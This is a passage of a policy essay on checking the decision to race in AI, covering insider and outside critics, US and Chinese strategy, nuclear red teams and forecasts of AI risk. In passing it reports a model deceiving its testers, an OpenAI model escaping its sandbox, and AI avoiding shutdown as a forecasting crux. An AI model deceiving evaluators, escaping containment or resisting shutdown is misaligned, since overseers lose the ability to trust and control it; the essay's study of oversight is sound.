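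He also rejects the arguments that America must beat China and that each American company must beat the others, because he thinks neither country, nor any company, is ready to build this technology safely. He has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit such people. His own history is better evidence for his view, since for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. Ending a researcher's financial ties to a company would not remove that kind of bias.

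People who stay can answer that the most useful criticism so far has depended on inside knowledge. An outsider could not have tested Anthropic's training methods as the Stress-Testing team did, or known in September that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its testers. Hubinger's public remarks also show that an employee can contradict the company's most reassuring account and keep a senior job. If everyone who shares Coxon's fears left, the remaining staff would agree with one another more. Experiments on group decisions suggest that an appointed critic has little effect in a group that already agrees.

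But alarmed insiders do not necessarily dissent. Coxon told TIME, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people do not voice disagreement in the meetings where leaders decide how fast to go. A researcher choosing whether to stay could ask themselves what decision they have changed in the past year and what result would make them leave.

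Anthropic's own standard for outside evaluators supports Bengio's side on one point. The company says evaluators should have the expertise to assess frontier models but should not own shares in the company they are judging. An employee who owns shares would not meet that standard, however honest they were.

METR meets the standard better because it took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It still depends on Anthropic for access, and a reviewer who fears losing access has a reason to soften its criticism. The record so far is encouraging, since METR publicly called the February report's evidence inadequate and later received far more access. The terms also vary between jobs. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 published in November, METR (2026) wrote the summary without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the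 text before METR approved it.

METR and the companies also draw on the same small group of experts. Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, was about to join METR when he wrote about leaving Anthropic. He thinks outside checks are important because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Former insiders know where to look for problems, but they may share their old colleagues' assumptions.

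Companies could compare the flaws found by inside and outside critics to measure what each group adds and estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose an internal team finds 12 flaws in a risk report and an outside team, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The outsiders found half of the flaws on the insiders' list, so they probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. The true number will be higher if both teams overlook the same kinds of problem, as people with similar training often do.

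Neither team is likely to find a flaw in an argument it hasn't been asked to examine. METR's published reviews of the August report cover its sections on misalignment and automated research, but according to thezvi, the report also has a section on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic could give someone who sincerely believes it should stop, such as Coxon or Bengio, full access to the evidence and ask them to review that section. The Church did something similar when it invited Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa. Anthropic could then publish the review with the board's reply.

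## Testing governments' belief that they can win an AI race safely

An AI company can argue that stopping alone would achieve little, because its rivals would carry on. Governments have more options, since they can impose rules on every company in their territory, negotiate with other countries and use secret intelligence about rivals' progress. The American and Chinese governments have both set up ways of checking AI models, but neither has announced an office whose job is to argue against the government's AI strategy.

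### What American and Chinese officials have said

On 23 July 2025 the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which contains more than 90 measures. Its opening, quoted in Asia Times, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" that the United States must win as it won the space race. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In a statement at the front, reproduced by the blogger Chiang, President Donald Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative.

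Chinese leaders talk less about winning, although in 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

| Document or speech | On leading in AI | On risk |
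|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping to the Politburo, April 2025 | China must face up to the gaps in its abilities and make breakthroughs to gain an advantage | AI brings unprecedented risks and must stay safe, reliable and controllable |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The United States must win | Agencies should support research on how models work and test them for threats to national security |
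| China's "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | More than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030 | Developers should deal with opaque models, false outputs and discrimination |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Development and security should advance together | Humans could lose control of AI |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | America leads partly because it refuses heavy regulation | Advanced AI creates new national security problems, especially in cybersecurity |

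No official in these documents says outright that their government can win an AI race safely, gives a probability that the race will end in catastrophe, or describes what would count as going too fast. The White House comes closest to implying that it can win safely. According to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), it promised in the plan that winning will bring a golden age of human flourishing. That promise assumes that Americans will control what they build, yet the White House also acknowledges in the plan that experts poorly understand the inner workings of frontier AI systems, which makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict.

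The American government also gives a different reason for seeking a lead than the companies do. Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier partly by what it can do for safety there. In the Action Plan, dominance is itself the source of security. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes AI supremacy over China as the foundation of the plan's national security case. A country could achieve that supremacy and still have no spare time to make its most powerful systems safe.

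Chinese officials treat control as a requirement, which implies that they think development and control are compatible. It is less clear that they are racing the United States to build superintelligence. The "AI Plus" targets are for spreading AI through the economy, and a government could meet them without trying to build superintelligence first. Public documents may leave out the most ambitious programmes. But if the American strategy is based on a mistaken view of what China wants, testing American models will not reveal the mistake.

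### The security case for racing

A hostile government that got far ahead in AI might break into military networks, design new weapons or coerce other countries. Slowing down would not protect against any of that. Officials who believe this can accept some added risk of an AI catastrophe if racing makes a rival's dominance much less likely.

A simplified comparison shows which estimates they need. Let *a* be the amount by which racing lowers the chance that a hostile rival comes to dominate, and *b* the amount by which it raises the chance of an AI catastrophe. If domination would cause harm *D* and a catastrophe would cause harm *C*, racing is better on average when *aD* > *bC*, or equivalently when *C*/*D* < *a*/*b*.

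Suppose racing cuts the chance of a rival's dominance from 50 to 20 percent and raises the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent. The reduction (*a*) is 30 points and the increase (*b*) is 5, so *a*/*b* is 6, and racing is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be less than six times as bad as domination by the rival. Someone who has human extinction in mind would probably refuse to race, unless they thought racing added almost nothing to the risk, in which case they could accept even if they considered a catastrophe far worse than domination. If racing only cut the rival's chance from 50 to 45 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.

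The figures are invented, but they show how much of the decision depends on things that laboratory tests can't measure. Testing models can help with *b* but reveals almost nothing about *a*, which depends on what the rival would do if America slowed down.

### Who checks the models and who checks the strategy

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff work with companies to test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models and the state of international competition, which is closer to strategy. In 2025 they compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found DeepSeek's behind in performance and security.

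That comparison is relevant to whether America is ahead, but the centre has an interest in the result. The Commerce Department is also responsible for helping to export American AI, so the department benefits when foreign buyers hear that Chinese models are worse.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, try to get round models' safeguards and look for signs that a model could escape human control. The institute can publish its results and warn ministers, but it cannot block a model's release.

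In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) describes it as his first to give the federal government a role in assessing advanced AI's security capabilities. Companies may let officials examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order explicitly gives the government no authority to require licences, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

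The government soon went further than voluntary access. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. American officials have shown that they can stop a company from selling a model. But they examined particular models, and the episode did not require them to ask whether the country should develop such models more slowly.

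Outsiders also cannot judge how well the checks work. Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government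 limit how fast capabilities grow.

A power to limit the pace of progress is the closest to a review of strategy, because officials could hardly use it well without asking what the country would lose by slowing down. As Transformer describes the three proposals, though, their evaluations cover companies and their models. An official who wanted to slow everyone down would have to make the strategic case, and no body would be responsible for examining it.

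Some public bodies have examined American AI strategy as a whole, mostly by asking how to win:

- The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, concluded in 2021 that America was unprepared to compete and needed to spend far more.
- In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.
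- The defence act that became law in December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. Its tasks include studying possible paths to AGI, rivals' progress and the risks of adopting such systems.

The steering committee has the broadest relevant remit of the three, and could ask whether a race to AGI is wise. But senior defence officials run it, and its job is to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI. It has no particular duty to argue that the United States should hold back.

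### The red teams that check nuclear weapons

American law already requires red teams in the assessment of nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992 and then had to judge without test explosions whether its ageing warheads still worked. President Bill Clinton ordered an annual assessment in 1995. Congress wrote the assessment into law in the defence act for 2003 and added a requirement for red teams.

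Three national laboratories assess US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the part that explodes, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* gives the current text of the law. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how the red teams worked in 2005 and 2006.

| Question | Law or practice |
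|---|---|
| Who appoints the red team? | The head of the laboratory whose assessment it will challenge |
| Who sits on it? | Experts from both of the other laboratories, and some retired staff |
| What can it examine? | The laboratory's whole assessment; members can interview staff without warning managers |
| What does it lack? | A budget, and the means to run experiments or gather data |
| Who receives its findings? | The head of the laboratory |
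| What reaches the president? | The laboratory head's own summary and discussion of the findings |

Each laboratory head sends a report to the energy secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council by 1 December. The secretaries of energy and defence must pass the reports to the president by 1 February "without change", though they can attach comments. The president must send the reports and any comments to Congress by 15 March. If the president doesn't, the laboratory heads must brief the armed services committees themselves.

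A president who would rather not hear the criticism therefore cannot easily keep it from Congress. The process is weaker at an earlier stage, because the red team reports only to the laboratory head it has criticised, who then decides how to summarise the criticism for everyone above. The head could legally reduce a serious objection to one mild sentence, and the secretaries would pass that sentence on unchanged.

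The law also lets the government set up a stronger check, "dual validation teams" from the design laboratory that is not responsible for a given warhead. These teams have access to all the data from past tests and must do their own calculations and experiments. Unlike the red teams, which are compulsory, these optional teams can gather evidence.

Rivalry between the laboratories probably helps. When GAO wrote its report, Los Alamos and Livermore were competing to design a new warhead, so each had experts who understood the other's work and had little reason to overlook its flaws. In an AI equivalent, engineers from Google and OpenAI might examine Anthropic's assessment. They would have the necessary knowledge, but they would also learn commercial secrets, and all three companies share an interest in finding that the industry can regulate itself.

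The weapons laboratories also have a useful way of stating doubt. For each critical part of a weapon's performance, they estimate the margin, which is how far it is from failing, and the uncertainty in that estimate. They want the margin to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty. Officials could apply this test to an AI race. Suppose they believe their country is six months ahead and needs four months to make its next system safe, which leaves a margin of two months. If intelligence about the rival could easily be wrong by three months, the plan fails the test, even though the best estimate shows enough time.

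The comparison between warheads and AI fails in three ways. Weapons scientists can check their models against data from decades of underground nuclear tests, but nobody has such data on superintelligent systems. A full nuclear assessment takes about 14 months, whereas OpenAI launched two major models between September and November 2026. Officials would tell the president about an urgent nuclear problem immediately rather than wait for the annual report, and an AI review would need the same exception far more often.

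The main limitation is that the red teams challenge only judgements about whether warheads are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume underground testing. They do not consider whether it should build more warheads or seek an arms treaty. A faithful copy for AI would improve reviews of models, which several bodies already carry out, but would not address whether to race. It is also unclear from the public record how well the original works, because the submissions to the president are classified and outsiders cannot count how often a red team has changed a conclusion.

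### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI risk

A review of strategy would have to address the risk from AI, on which informed people are very far apart. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow that gap through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

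The institute recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 people who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in the field. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

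Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| Sceptical | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent |

At the end, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The discussion was only part of the reason it had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

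Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

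The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group thought of what had happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both assumptions are defensible, and in eight weeks of argument nobody found a way to test them.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

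Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent might think there is a 20 percent chance of some reassuring development. Their estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The average, weighted by the likelihood of each result, is still 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). A government could ask each adviser for figures like these before a debate. An adviser who cannot name any event that would change their estimate is of limited use in a review.

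The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. Progress in alignment research mattered most to the worried participants, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI seeking power in a harmful way. Since 2023 the sceptics have had more evidence to consider, including the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox. The institute could now ask the same 22 people for new estimates to see whether they respond to demonstrations as they said they would.

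Scientists who try adversarial collaboration seem to change their minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34 percent described some shift in belief, 24 percent described none, and most of the rest said it was complicated. These results rely on people's own accounts of themselves and their opponents. Many such scientists can also run an experiment together to see whose prediction fails, which isn't possible for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100.

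Forecasting records do not yet resolve the dispute, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from a larger 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI did win gold by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. A president therefore could not tell which adviser to believe about catastrophe by checking who had the best forecasting record.

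Advisers may find it easier to agree on policy than on the odds. One sceptic thought a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. Two advisers whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 could therefore support the same precaution. They might still disagree about one that involves a large sacrifice, such as giving up the lead to China, where the comparison of *a* and *b* matters.

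### A red team for the decision to race

In AI policy, red teaming usually means attacking a model. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, defined it as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system. Detailed public proposals for a "Team B" on national AI strategy are hard to find. The Covid-19 inquiry's call for outsiders to challenge Britain's emergency planning is probably the nearest official model. But it concerns preparing for disasters, and a government could follow it fully while still pursuing an AI race that leads to one.

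Congress could assemble a strategy review largely from existing parts. It could require the White House to explain in writing, twice a year, why racing was still better than the alternatives, and to estimate how each option would affect the danger from rivals and from AI itself. A red team would then see the same intelligence and the results of model tests. Unlike the nuclear red teams, it would write its own summary for the president and Congress, and the White House would have to answer in writing.

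Much of the evidence would be secret. Few AI researchers have security clearances, and the companies would worry about who saw their plans. The nuclear assessments show that classified criticism can still reach Congress, but the public would have to take the conclusions on trust. The administration's refusal to publish even its testing framework suggests that it would release little voluntarily. Congress could at least require it to publish the question the reviewers were asked, their names and the date they reported.

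Industry would probably object that reviews take time. When officials were drafting the 2026 order, company representatives argued that examining models for longer would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that the 30 days in the final order were fewer than some in the industry had expected. This objection is weaker against a review of strategy than against testing before release, because a strategy review would not need to delay any particular model. A greater danger is that the review would go out of date. A report finished in January could assume a lead that had disappeared by March, so the team would need to report again whenever an agreed warning sign appeared.

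Politics may be harder to manage. The Team B of 1976 reached the alarming conclusion that its members had largely held beforehand, and the Forecasting Research Institute's figures show how much the choice of members could matter here. A panel of its worried participants would have told a president that the risk was 20 percent, while a panel of its sceptics would have said 0.12 percent. A president could therefore get almost any answer by choosing the panel, even if every member was sincere, well informed and willing to work for weeks. Leaders of both parties could each appoint some of the members, but opinion on AI risk does not closely follow party lines, so the law would also have to require a range of views on AI.

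A list of the events that would change each panel member's mind would be more useful than a single verdict. The White House could then say in advance which of those events would lead it to slow down. If one of them happened and officials didn't slow down, Congress could ask them why.

Rivals might learn of the review as well. Chinese officials who heard that Washington doubted its own strategy might press ahead, expecting the Americans to give way. They might also take the doubts as a sign that an agreement was possible. It is hard to know which reaction would be stronger.

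But American officials influence their rivals even without a review. A Chinese planner who reads that the United States seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance has good reason to speed up, much as fear of an American first strike may have driven part of the Soviet build-up. Some members of the red team could play China's leaders and work out how each American step would look from Beijing and what offer might persuade them to slow down.
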